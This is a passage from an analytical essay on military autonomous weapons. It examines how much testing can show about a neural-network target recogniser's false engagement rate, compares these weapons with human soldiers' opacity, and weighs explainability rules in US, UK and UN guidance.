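The original search area contains two howitzers and 200 civilian vehicles. With 90% detection, the battery will make 1.8 correct attacks on average if it sends enough munitions to attack everything that scores 0.8 or more. The number of wrong attacks depends on the false engagement rate.

| False engagement rate | Clean trials needed to show it | Wrong attacks per mission | Share of all attacks that are wrong | Wrong attacks in 500 missions |
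|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 2 | 53% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 0.2 | 10% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 0.02 | 1% | 10 |

The top row is the original example. The maker of that recogniser could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate on civilian vehicles. If the intelligence is out of date and the howitzers have left, every attack will be wrong, however accurate the recogniser is.

The rate in the bottom row looks good for one mission, but over a long war it still means ten burned vehicles. The rate alone is not enough to tell whether the law allows that.

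### Aircraft and driverless cars

Computer scientists have argued since the 1990s about how much testing can prove. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered critical airliner systems, which must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They showed that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for some time without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run for that long again without failing. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would therefore require watching the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

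Their formula can be applied to the munition by counting encounters instead of hours. After t₀ clean encounters, the chance that the next t will also be clean is

t₀/(t + t₀).

After 300 trucks without a wrong attack, the chance of getting past the 200 vehicles in the search area without one is 300/500, or 60%. After 30,000 trucks without a wrong attack, it is 99.3%.

Kalra and Paddock reached a similar result for cars, concluding that test-driving alone cannot show that driverless cars are safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015. Measuring a death rate of that size to within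 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet of 100 cars.

The amount of testing needed depends on how rare the failures have to be, so these results don't rule out proof by testing for every dangerous machine, though they are often quoted as if they did. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, a few million miles without a failure would be enough to show that a car has an acceptable rate of injuries or crashes. A rich army could also manage to test on thirty thousand trucks, at least if it can use recorded images. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that other writers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what tests can prove. They had never proposed one, and thought it would be absurd to apply the same limit to every system.

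Car makers can test on the roads where their customers will drive, but an army cannot fly its munition over an enemy's farmland before the war. It may therefore run many trials without testing the munition in the conditions where it will be used.

### What the numbers assume

The formula treats each trial as independent of the others, but most pictures of vehicles are not. At 30 frames per second, a camera records 30,000 frames of trucks in under 17 minutes, and the recogniser can process them all in little more than two. If those frames show only 100 trucks, testers have learned much less than the count suggests. With m frames of each truck and a correlation of ρ between the results for two frames of the same truck, n frames are worth roughly

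n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 30,000 frames, 300 per truck and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 199, and the upper bound on the rate is 1.5% instead of 0.01%. The thousands of frames that Safdar and colleagues used, for instance, all showed vehicles on the same desert circle. A buyer should ask how many different vehicles, places and days the test included before asking how many images.

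Test conditions also have to match conditions of use. Suppose the recogniser wrongly attacks one in five trucks that stand on flattened ground and no others, and that 5% of the trucks in the search area stand on such ground. Its false engagement rate there is 1%, which means two wrong attacks per mission. If every truck in the test stood on untouched grass, even 30,000 trials without a wrong attack would not have revealed the fault. A test on 300 trucks chosen at random from places like the search area probably would have, because about 15 of them would have stood on flattened ground, and the chance of the recogniser attacking none of those 15 is under 4%. A small representative test can therefore be more useful than a large unrepresentative one. The example is plausible because networks trained on radar images do use the ground around vehicles.

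Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that test cases must be statistically representative of real use. They noted that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knew how to test it in one environment and calculate its reliability in a different one. They also explained why software engineers cannot use safety margins as bridge builders do. An engineer can load a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry and conclude that it will hold under less. But software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of inputs, so a recogniser that copes with a difficult picture may still fail on an easy one.

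The model also has to stay the same. Strigini makes this point about the RAND calculation in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion (Jones 2025). He thinks the conclusion about cars is right, but notes that the argument assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. If engineers retrain the munition's network after it attacks a harvester, they may fix that fault and create another. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) saw no way to be confident in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

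A maker might reply that its previous ten versions all met the requirement. The article also gives a formula for this case. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n attempts should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that probability is 11/12, so the new version has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. The calculation assumes that the new version resembles the old ones.

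Finding faults one at a time becomes steadily less productive. In test data from a command and control system, the average time to the next failure grew by a factor of about 3.7 between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew by a factor of nearly 12. Engineers tend to find the common faults early, and the remaining ones rarely cause failures.

An enemy who adapts is a worse problem, because a false engagement rate is an average over the vehicles the munition meets. If the enemy learns that the munition confuses harvesters with howitzers, it can hide its howitzers in farmyards. The munition will then meet many more harvesters than it did in the tests, and its false engagement rate will rise even though the network has not changed. Drugs have a similar problem when bacteria become resistant, but an enemy can also study the test results and exploit a weakness deliberately.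 Testers should have a team of their own play the enemy, but a clean result would show only that this team found no trick in the time it had.

Simulation makes it easy to run many trials, but it does not remove these doubts. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that faster computers allow much more testing than in 1993, but added that the remaining doubt is whether the simulator and the method of deciding which results count as failures can be trusted. Suppose 30,000 simulated trials support a rate of 1 in 10,000, but engineers think there is a 10% chance that the simulator leaves out something that would raise the rate to 1%. The expected rate is about 1 in 900, or 0.22 wrong attacks per mission instead of 0.02. Millions more simulated trials could not bring the expected number below 0.2 per mission. A few hundred pictures of real vehicles, taken in the right places, would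 be more useful.

### How an explanation can improve a test

Suppose one truck in 1,000 stands on flattened ground, and the recogniser again attacks one in five of those. The overall rate is 2 in 10,000. Testers who pick trucks at random would need about 15,000 for a 95% chance of seeing even one false engagement. If an attribution map or an occlusion test has suggested that the ground raises the score, they can park trucks on flattened ground and would need only 14 for the same chance. Finding the fault would matter a great deal if the army later moved the munition to a region where half the trucks stand on such ground, because the false engagement rate there would be 10%.

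An explanation can be useful in this way without being reliable. If the map is wrong, the testers have wasted 14 trucks. Using a map to leave out tests is much more dangerous, because a map that gives the ground a contribution of zero does not prove that the network ignores it, as Bilodeau and colleagues showed. Reviewers should therefore use maps only to add tests.

A system's design can justify skipping some tests, which a saliency map cannot do. If software reliably isolates the vehicle from its background and passes only the vehicle to the network, the network cannot respond to the ground, and testers do not need to try every kind of soil. They have to test the isolation step instead, which is easier to judge by eye.

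Explanations cannot replace the tests either. Even someone who understood the network perfectly would not know how many trucks in the search area stand on flattened ground, or how often dust hides a vehicle's outline. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point in 1993 about mathematical proofs that a program is correct. A proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the real surroundings may not match that description.

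### Testing less by allowing less

An army can also reduce the testing it needs by restricting where, when and against what it uses the munition. Suppose the recogniser might have to work in five kinds of terrain, four seasons, three times of day and four kinds of weather, among ten types of civilian vehicle. That makes 2,400 combinations. Showing a rate below 1% in each would take 300 clean trials per combination, or 720,000 in total. If the army allows the munition only over open desert on summer nights, in two kinds of weather, where six types of vehicle are found, there are only 12 combinations, which need 3,600 trials.

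Testers could cut the larger figure by assuming that similar combinations give similar results. But that assumption is risky for a neural network, and the best reason to accept or reject it would be an explanation of what the network responds to. Testers have less need of the assumption when the limits are narrow.

Limits also give the munition fewer chances to make a mistake. If intelligence places both howitzers in one fifth of the original area, the munition might encounter 40 civilian vehicles instead of 200. At a false engagement rate of 1%, it would make 0.4 wrong attacks on average instead of 2, while still making 1.8 correct ones. A shorter flight gives vehicles less time to drive into the area and the weather less time to change. Restricting the target type helps when few civilian objects resemble the target. For example, few objects on a farm emit signals like those of an air-defence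 radar.

Ordinary code can stop the munition from attacking outside set coordinates or after a set time, as long as its navigation works. A rule against attacking near farm machinery is harder to enforce, because it needs either a person who knows where the machinery is or a second recogniser to detect it, which the army would also have to test.

### American and British guidance

The US Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems (DoD, 2024) addresses many of these problems. Testers must have a dataset that shares nothing with the training data and that developers never see. It should represent real operations, include examples unlike those in training, and grow over time. Test plans must account for conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits and identify changes that may call for new tests. Testers must also detect when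 the data a fielded system receives begins to drift from what it was built for.

The manual calls for measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, but does not set an acceptable error rate or a number of trials. Precision is the share of objects identified as targets that are targets. A tester who calculated it for a realistic mix of vehicles would discover the problem shown in the top row of the base-rate table. But if half the test pictures showed howitzers, the same recogniser would have a precision of almost 99%.

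The Pentagon treats testing as only a partial substitute for explanation. Under the manual, evaluators also consider how well people can interpret the model's decisions, and how well users can predict and interpret the system's behavior, including when it leaves its expected limits. The procedures focus on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, as the munition's network did. They exclude generative AI and reinforcement learning until their test methods mature.

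Two guidebooks cover the earlier tests, which take place during development. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) tells testers to examine emergent behaviour and whether users trust a system as much as it deserves. DoD's guidebook for autonomous systems (2025) recommends adversarial testing, continuous testing and runtime assurance, which means monitoring a system in operation and intervening if it leaves safe limits. It also mentions certifying a system task by task, much as the defenders of opaque medical software would approve a program only for decisions on which it has been tested.

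Britain's general requirements for military AI, set out in JSP 936, include testing, but outsiders have little evidence of how demanding the tests are. Charles Ovink of the UN's disarmament office told a House of Lords inquiry, the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023), that it was not clear that anyone had a proven way to test non-deterministic systems, in which the same test may give different results. That concern does not apply to the munition's network, because its weights are fixed and the same picture always gets the same score. But Ovink also warned that differences between the test environment and the place of use can lead to unpredictable outcomes, and this does apply to the network.

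### Who checks the tests

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the realistic trials that major American weapons undergo before full use. Under the 2024 manual, the director also approves exceptions to the procedures for systems on the office's oversight list. In a report on its work that year, DOT&E said that testers must combine digital models with live data to validate and update the models. Checking a simulator against live data is the right way to address doubts about it, but this needs people, test ranges and time.

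In March 2025 the think tank CNAS (2025) called for a technically grounded framework for AI and autonomous systems across the armed forces, including virtual and live testing. Two months later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He argued that the office had redundant functions.

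The armed services' own test agencies plan and run most trials, so the cut does not by itself reduce the number of trucks in a test, but it leaves fewer people outside the services to ask whether the trucks were the right ones. For a learned recogniser, that question is harder to answer than whether there were enough trucks, and the services that want the weapon have less reason to ask it. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told the Lords committee that military acquisition has built-in safety mechanisms, such as legal review, but a review that relies on test reports can be no more reliable than the tests.

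### "Realistic" or "representative" simulations

On 2 September 2026 the UN expert group discussed what kind of testing its text should recommend. The chair's latest version of paragraph 40(a) mentioned testing autonomous weapons, including in simulations, but no longer described the simulations as "realistic". According to the United Nations transcript, Australia wanted the word back because realistic simulations give people confidence in a system and inform their judgement. Mexico also preferred it, arguing that tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Ukraine said simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use.

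Britain asked whether simulations were always necessary and suggested adding "when necessary", since a state might establish a weapon's performance by other means. That is reasonable if the other means are live trials, but hardly any army could stage 30,000 live encounters. Spain would have accepted a mention of testing and evaluation alone.

Utrecht University and its partner were more concerned that the chair had also removed the word "variable" before "environments". They feared this would allow a state to test a weapon in a few settings unlike those where it would fight. They proposed testing in "representative and anticipated operational environments", with simulation as one possible method. The ICRC had also suggested a reference to representativeness, and Mexico was willing to accept it.

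"Representative" is a better word than "realistic", because a simulation can be realistic in every detail and still show 30,000 trucks only on untouched grass. Testers could not learn from a clean result how the weapon would treat trucks on flattened ground. A calculated false engagement rate depends on whether the mix of vehicles, places and conditions in the tests matches the mix the weapon will meet. "Anticipated" is also useful, because it requires a state to write down where it expects to use the weapon, and a reviewer can then compare that list with the tests.

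## The comparison with human soldiers

Armies have never been able to explain how a soldier's brain recognises a howitzer, and they send soldiers to fight anyway. Opponents of an explainability rule can build an argument on this fact:

1. Nobody can trace a soldier's decision to fire through the cells of the soldier's brain.
2. The reasons soldiers give afterwards are often not what caused the decision.
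3. Armies nevertheless deploy soldiers on the strength of their training and record.
4. It is therefore a double standard to reject a munition with an equally good record because nobody can explain its scores.

The best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). It reviews experiments in which people did not realise that something had influenced their response, and concludes that we may have little or no direct access to our higher mental processes. On this view, people explain themselves mostly by judging what would plausibly cause such behaviour.

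In a later experiment, participants picked the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

Psychologists still disagreed about how much to trust people's reports of their own thinking. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats Nisbett and Wilson's dispute with Ericsson and Simon as typical of the polarised views on introspection. One critic reanalysed a follow-up study and found that its participants had some access to the causes of their judgements. But in another experiment, people who reconstructed their thinking from memory forgot or invented a good deal of it in every task. A soldier at an inquiry also has to answer from memory. The evidence supports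 the word "often" in the argument above, but it would not support "always".

### The kind of explanation people give

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, make a general case against holding algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than people, mainly with courts, banks and public offices in mind. They cite research in which prejudicial news coverage affected judges about as much as jurors, although most of them tried hard to be impartial. A judge's written reasons may therefore leave out a decisive influence on the ruling, but courts still accept them.

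Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three levels at which we can explain behaviour. At the physical level, the munition dived because of currents in a chip. At the design level, it dived because certain weights and layers produced a total of 2.3. At the intentional level, where we talk about beliefs and desires, it dived because it took an unloading pipe for a gun barrel. People explain themselves at the intentional level, and Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should be explained at that level too. They would accept a list of how much each factor counted, or a statement of what would have changed the result.

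Their article can be used to argue against an explainability rule, but they support a right to an explanation. What they oppose is requiring people to be shown how a system works internally. They also make an exception for weapons when they assume that built-in bias is a smaller problem in algorithms than in people. That assumption excludes tools designed to harm groups of people, and their example of such a tool is lethal autonomous weapons.

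Critics reply that an image network's behavior may have no intentional explanation. The network might respond to some combination of pixel values for which nobody has a word, in which case "it took the pipe for a barrel" is just a convenient story. Zerilli and colleagues thought that serviceable explanations of deep networks already existed, but the tests of attribution maps give reason to doubt it. The munition may therefore fail the human standard too. A fair test would collect gunners' accounts of what they rely on and the explanation program's account of what the network relies on, then show the gunners and the network the same howitzers with the barrels removed and compare how well each account predicts the answers.

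The critics also defend a stricter standard for algorithms because people design them. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's stability software pushed the nose down because it "believed" the nose was too high. That is a good intentional explanation, but preventing another crash required knowing that the design relied heavily on one sensor, which had failed. Engineers can look up such facts and change the design, but they can't redesign a soldier's brain. The critics conclude that we should by default make algorithms as transparent as is reasonably feasible.

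This is a good reason to give a weapon reviewer the details of the munition's sensor, training images and threshold. It does not justify a ban on deep networks, because engineers can disclose every weight and still have no short explanation of why the harvester scored 0.91.

### Wood's case against making explainability central

Wood agrees that humans are opaque, but his argument depends more on who would use an explanation, and when. He starts with autonomous weapons that contain no AI, or only simple AI, where the demand for explainability is either irrelevant or trivially met. He adds that opacity can be harmless. In DARPA trials, AI pilots reliably outperformed humans in several aspects of dogfighting. These systems are almost certainly opaque, but Wood thinks targeting mistakes are much less likely between fighter jets than elsewhere.

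He then turns to opaque weapons that could easily hit the wrong thing. If nobody supervises the weapon, nobody can read an explanation during the mission. An explanation before launch would have to list every angle, temperature and lighting condition that might affect a decision, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete. If somebody does supervise it, a short explanation may leave out the factor that matters, while a full one takes too long to read and may require training in computer science.

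Wood thinks explanations could even do harm. Commanders may believe that a soldier trained on one explainable system can run another, or that reading explanations can replace long practice. Explainability would then become a "check box" that lets an army field a weapon nobody really knows how to handle. Wood would prefer dedicated handlers who train with a particular system from its development onwards and learn when they can rely on it.

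Wood's historical example is the USS Vincennes, whose crew mistook the Iranian airliner for an F-14. He blames poor teamwork between people and machines, and quotes a description of the crew as overconfident in their combat system. But if the crew rejected a correct identification, as Kahn and colleagues wrote, the example helps Wood less, because a good explanation might have persuaded them to believe the system.

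The experiments on operators mostly support his doubts about explanations in combat. But his conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because he says that engineers, designers and troubleshooters should have explanations "to the greatest extent possible" and assumes that states make an honest effort to review their weapons. His argument is consistent with a rule that requires an explanation during development but not on the operator's screen.

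### Whether soldiers are opaque in a safer way

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people, but says this is not enough. The opaque processes in human brains evolved slowly, in similar environments, and are much the same in everyone, whereas those in AI systems change quickly and vary with the data and goals that developers choose. For example, Hill expects people to go on being racist in predictable ways, but fears that AI will be racist in new and better-hidden ways.

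An officer may find a soldier's mistakes easier to predict than a neural network's. The officer can guess that a tired crew might mistake a harvester for a howitzer at dusk, because the officer might make the same mistake. Belloni and colleagues tested a neural network for radar images that needed to see grass around a howitzer to recognise it, which few officers would guess.

A soldier and a network could have identical test scores that differ greatly in how well they predict performance in a new place. This is a problem for the claim that an equally good record should earn equal trust. A recruit who has learned to recognise howitzers in a field will normally recognise one on a road. But the infrared detector built by Safdar and colleagues lost most of its accuracy on vehicles only slightly further away than those in its training data.

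But we may overrate how well we understand each other. Young (2022), in an article for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues. The researchers think people demand explanations from algorithms and not from judges or doctors partly because people wrongly believe they understand how humans decide. Feeling that we understand someone is therefore poor evidence that we do. It would be more useful to show officers difficult pictures and ask which a gunner would get wrong and which the network would. If they predicted the gunner's errors no better than the network's, the appeal to shared psychology would be much weaker.

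Hill concludes that AI should meet a higher standard of transparency. But he judges opaque processes by how stable, uniform and safe they are, and he accepts that a single kind of AI, observed over a long time and as predictable as people, might be no different from us. An army could get much closer to these conditions by keeping one version of the network for years and recording what it does. Hill's argument is strongest against networks that engineers retrain every few months.

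### Questions, orders and punishment

An officer can ask a gunner why he fired at a harvester. The gunner's answer may be wrong, but the officer can question him further, compare his account with the other crew members' accounts, and ask what he would do if the harvester's pipe were folded away. The officer can then forbid the crew to fire at anything beside a barn. They will understand the order at once, whereas the munition would need new software and new tests before it could apply the same restriction.

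Officers also challenge each other's reasons before an attack. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that group discussion guarantees good reasons. They cite an experiment in which people at a photocopier were more willing to let someone jump the queue if that person said "because I have to make copies" than if they gave no reason, although the reason added no information. They admit that the setting was informal. Officers who have to approve a strike have more cause to pay attention to what the reasons say.

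Some philosophers add that giving a reason commits people to it. Participants in the experiment with the switched photographs kept choosing the face they had been tricked into defending when researchers asked them to choose again. In a similar study about policy statements, the changed opinions lasted at least a week, especially among people who had justified them. A gunner who says he fires only at vehicles with a gun barrel will likewise try to follow that rule, and his comrades will object if he doesn't, so an invented reason can become a real one. A program that draws attribution maps doesn't influence the network it describes in this way, so a wrong map will stay wrong unless engineers intervene.

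Soldiers who commit themselves to the reasons they give are easier to predict afterwards. But predicting what the gunner will do next does little to help an inquiry establish why the farmer died. People can also commit themselves to a bad reason as firmly as to a good one.

Soldiers, unlike munitions, can also be punished. Zerilli and colleagues answer that punishment exists because human motives lead people astray, and machines have no such motives to correct. That is a reasonable answer for looting or revenge, but a weaker one for carelessness, since the threat of punishment also makes people more careful. It cannot have that effect on a munition, so other people have to take that care, and the law can hold commanders and others responsible. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests building military robots that respond appropriately to blame, but this would be no use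 in a munition that destroys itself when it strikes.

### Killing for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) object to autonomous weapons, even ones that decide as well as people do. They argue that a machine cannot act for moral reasons. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who obeys every rule but is unmoved by killing people. Most of us would be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited such soldiers, although they might hit the same targets as anyone else.

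If the objection succeeds, it counts equally against explainable and unexplainable weapons. Engineers could replace the munition's network with one whose every step people can follow, and the munition would still not care about the farmer. Purves and colleagues do not regard the objection as decisive, since they accept that it could be outweighed if the machines made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers.

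Other philosophers dispute the objection itself. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* is a short reply to it. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) points out that real soldiers do not always act for the right reasons either. It argues that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one.

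The roboticist Ronald Arkin has also compared machines with actual soldiers. According to *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, his benchmark is to perform better than the average human soldier, and he based it mainly on a 2006 US Army survey from the Iraq war. By the article's account, American troops admitted to, or saw and did not report, a staggering number of war crimes. The survey concerns misconduct and ignorance of the law, whereas the munition's problem is that it mistakes harvesters for howitzers. An army might still prefer a machine that never takes revenge, but to compare the munition with soldiers at identifying targets, testers would have to show both the same pictures. Soldiers might not do well, given how often the West Point cadets misidentified aircraft.

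### One fault in 100 munitions

Suppose the munition and an average gun crew each have a 2% chance of attacking a harvester they encounter. An army sends out either 100 crews or 100 munitions that all run the same network, and each encounters one harvester. The average number of wrong attacks is 2 in both cases.

If the crews err independently, the chance of 10 or more wrong attacks is about 1 in 29,000. The munitions, however, may err together. In the extreme case, there is a 2% chance that the local harvesters have some feature that the network mistakes for part of a howitzer, and if they do, all 100 munitions attack them by mistake. The chance of 10 or more wrong attacks is then 1 in 50.

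Reality lies somewhere between. For *n* attackers with an error probability *p* and a correlation ρ between the errors of any two, the variance of the number of wrong attacks is

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

| Correlation between errors | Average wrong attacks | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 14 |

Soldiers' errors are also correlated, because soldiers share training, orders and rumours. In the shootdown of the Navy jet in 2003, each mistaken report made the other units more confident. Munitions' errors are not quite perfectly correlated, since the munitions see different harvesters from different angles. But even a correlation of 0.1 more than triples the spread, and the correlation is probably well above that for copies of one network flying over the same region in the same week. An enemy who finds a trick that fools one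 copy can also use it on the rest.

Zerilli and colleagues considered a similar objection, that one algorithm can affect far more people than one human decision-maker. They replied that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country, and that the standard should depend on the stakes, whoever decides. If we accept this, the manual from which all 100 crews learned to recognise howitzers is a closer human counterpart to the network than a single gunner is. Crews across the army would also repeat a mistake in the manual, but any officer can read it.

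Because the fault is repeated in every munition, engineers who find it can correct them all with one update, while an army would have to retrain its crews one by one. This makes an explanation more valuable for a network than for a soldier. An engineer who discovers that flattened ground raises the score in one weapon knows that it does so in all 100.

An army can also limit the damage without any explanation. If it launches 10 munitions first and checks what they hit before launching more, a fault shared by all the munitions causes 10 wrong attacks instead of 100, and the average number of wrong attacks falls from 2 to 0.2.

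### Dogs and older missiles

Wood prefers the comparison with combat dogs, whose handlers can predict their behavior without reading their minds. An animal psychologist who understands dogs in general may still be worse at predicting a particular dog than its handler is. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, including sniffing because there might be food and sniffing because there certainly is. He doubts that a stranger could learn to do this from a written description.

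The example supports the case for explanation more than he intends. He knows what Buddy is after, and he writes that "why he is sniffing impacts on what responsibilities I have". This is an intentional explanation in Dennett's terms, and it makes Buddy predictable to him. The munition's crew would be in a similar position if they knew that it targets long, hot shapes.

An army that took the comparison with dogs seriously would give each system a handler who has long experience with it and stays close enough to intervene. Only the version of the munition with a video link could meet this standard, because the crew can't watch the other version after launch. Crews use each munition only once, but they can get to know its network from earlier flights and simulations, until an update changes it. Unlike one dog's misbehavior, a fault in the network can affect every munition that runs it.

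Older fire-and-forget missiles suggest a different standard. A crew that launches an anti-radiation missile needs to know when it works and when it doesn't, and according to Wood that is enough for responsible use. This precedent shows that soldiers can lawfully use a weapon whose workings they could not explain, but the engineers who wrote the missile's rules understood them, so it does not show that armies have accepted weapons nobody could explain. These missiles also home in on radar emissions, which harvesters do not produce.

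Missiles are a more awkward precedent for moral critics of autonomous weapons. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that these critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a person or an autonomous weapon kills a combatant. They ask whether the critics' concerns differ from concerns about long-distance weapons guided by humans.

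### What a consistent standard would require

The comparison with soldiers shows that opacity alone is a poor reason to ban a weapon, because the same reason would disqualify every army. It also shows that a rule should not require anyone to trace a network's score through billions of arithmetic operations, since we ask nothing like that of a gunner.

But people who want consistency can either raise the standard for humans or lower it for machines. Zerilli and colleagues want high-stakes decisions to face the strictest checks, such as independent reviews and published reasons, whether a person or a machine makes them. They would probably also accept a stricter standard for AI that could become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because otherwise there would be little point in using it. Armies that buy autonomous weapons usually hope for similar improvements over human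 soldiers.

Armies also do not rely on training and record alone when they deploy soldiers. They give them rules of engagement, put officers over them, and investigate when something goes wrong. A munition approved only on a good test record would be held to a lower standard than a soldier. To hold it to the same standard, an army would need limits on where the munition may fly, people who know how it tends to behave, and logs that an inquiry can examine. Engineers would also have to search harder for faults in the munition than an army would in any one soldier, because the same fault can repeat in every copy and nobody can guess it by imagining themselves in the munition's place.

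## What each type of rule would permit and forbid

Rules on a weapon's model, its effects, its users' understanding and its records can conflict, with one permitting a weapon that another forbids. Three weapons that find their targets in different ways show where the rules differ.

Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, flies over a wide area and dives at a radar if the radar's emissions meet criteria that engineers have written down. Its operator knows what kind of radar it will attack, but not which one.

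With some drones used in Ukraine, an operator picks a vehicle on a video screen and a neural network then keeps the drone pointed at it, so the attack can continue even if jamming cuts the radio link. The operator knows the target, but nobody can fully explain how the network follows it.

The third weapon is the hypothetical howitzer munition, whose network chooses its own targets.

These descriptions cover what each design does, not every use of it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

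| Rule | Harpy | Tracking drone | Howitzer munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: no opaque networks | Permitted | Forbidden, unless the rule covers only autonomous weapons | Forbidden |
| Effects: people can anticipate and limit them | Permitted only where users know which radars could trigger it and who is near them | Usually permitted | Permitted only in conditions like those of its tests |
| Users: they understand it well enough for their jobs | Permitted with training | Permitted with training | Permitted if knowing its error rates is enough, forbidden if somebody must know what raises the score |
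| Records: investigators can reconstruct an attack | Forbidden unless it sends or stores the signal it detected | Permitted if the ground station saves the video, though the last seconds may be missing | Permitted if it sends its images and scores |

### Why the model rule stops the tracking drone

The model rule permits Harpy, whose operator does not know which target it will attack, and forbids the weapon whose operator does know. Suppose an area contains three radars that meet Harpy's criteria, and one of them stands beside a clinic. If Harpy is equally likely to find any of them first, there is a one in three chance that it will dive at the one beside the clinic. An operator who had read all the criteria would still not know which radar Harpy would attack.

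The tracking drone's operator has just looked at the vehicle and its surroundings. If jamming cuts the link ten seconds before impact, a drone flying at 100 km/h has about 280 metres left to travel. In that time the network might switch to another vehicle, perhaps for reasons nobody could explain, but that vehicle would probably be close to the one the operator chose.

A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover the tracking drone. The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator sets the target's parameters, so it includes Harpy. It excludes the tracking drone because a person has identified and selected the vehicle. The ICRC likewise excludes weapons that are autonomous only in "locking on" to targets defined in advance. But a rule can also cover semi-autonomous weapons, as the explainability requirement in the Pentagon's directive does.

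Drafters could limit the model rule to networks that select targets. The rule would then permit the drone and still forbid the howitzer munition, which is probably what most supporters of such a rule want. Some cases would be borderline, however. If the vehicle drives behind trees and the network searches for it again, the network may settle on a similar vehicle that comes out on the other side, which is close to selecting a target. The rule could address this by limiting the search to a few seconds and to the area near the vehicle's last position.

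A manufacturer could also try to evade the rule by splitting the howitzer recogniser in two. A network would detect whether an object has a long tube and tracks, and a line of ordinary code would trigger an attack if it has both. That line would be easy to understand, but nobody could explain why the network had classified a wheeled harvester as having tracks. A model rule therefore has to cover every step from the sensor to the attack.

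### Why a readable weapon can fail

Harpy's engineers can explain its criteria completely, but an effects rule may still forbid its use. The ICRC counts military radars among objects that are military by nature, which makes them some of the easier targets for an autonomous weapon. Users still have to judge every possible strike in advance, however. This may be simple over a desert with no civilians, but over a busy port a commander would need to know whether any civilian ship's radar could meet the criteria and who lives beside the military radars.

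The ICRC also discusses loitering weapons sent against radars as part of a larger attack on an enemy's air defences. It says a commander assessing each strike may consider what it contributes to the whole attack. This can increase the military advantage counted in the proportionality test, but the commander still has to estimate the civilian harm. To reduce uncertainty about that harm, the ICRC would limit the area, duration and number of strikes and keep such weapons away from civilians, and these limits don't depend on whether the software is readable.

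A records rule would forbid Harpy if the weapon destroys itself without sending or storing the signal it detected, because investigators could read all its criteria and still not know what met them. The rule would permit the howitzer munition, despite its opacity, if it sends its images and scores, because investigators could then reconstruct its attack in detail. The rule would also permit a munition that attacked every vehicle it detected, as long as it kept good records. States need such a rule for investigations, but it can only supplement a rule on effects.

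### Explainable to whom

The people Britain named, those who make decisions about developing and using a weapon, need different information. A commander may be satisfied to know that the howitzer munition attacks one harvester in ten. An engineer who has to correct that error would want to know what raises the score, and if the rule requires that information, the munition might fail the test.

Harpy could also fail if its software is secret. If a state buys such a munition and the manufacturer will not disclose the targeting criteria, the manufacturer's engineers can explain the weapon but the state's legal reviewer cannot. The weapon would pass a rule that lets anyone provide the explanation, but fail a rule that requires the reviewer to be able to explain it.

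An explainability rule needs to specify who must be able to understand the explanation. Otherwise, each state can choose the person who is easiest to satisfy. The chair of the UN group dealt with a similar question in the paragraph on training. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the morning of 2 September, he reworded it to refer more specifically to the people who control a weapon, since they may not be the same as those in the wider chain of command.

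### "Adequately", "to the extent feasible" or no qualifier

Without a qualifier, a strict reader could use the requirement even against Harpy, because its operator cannot predict exactly where it will strike.

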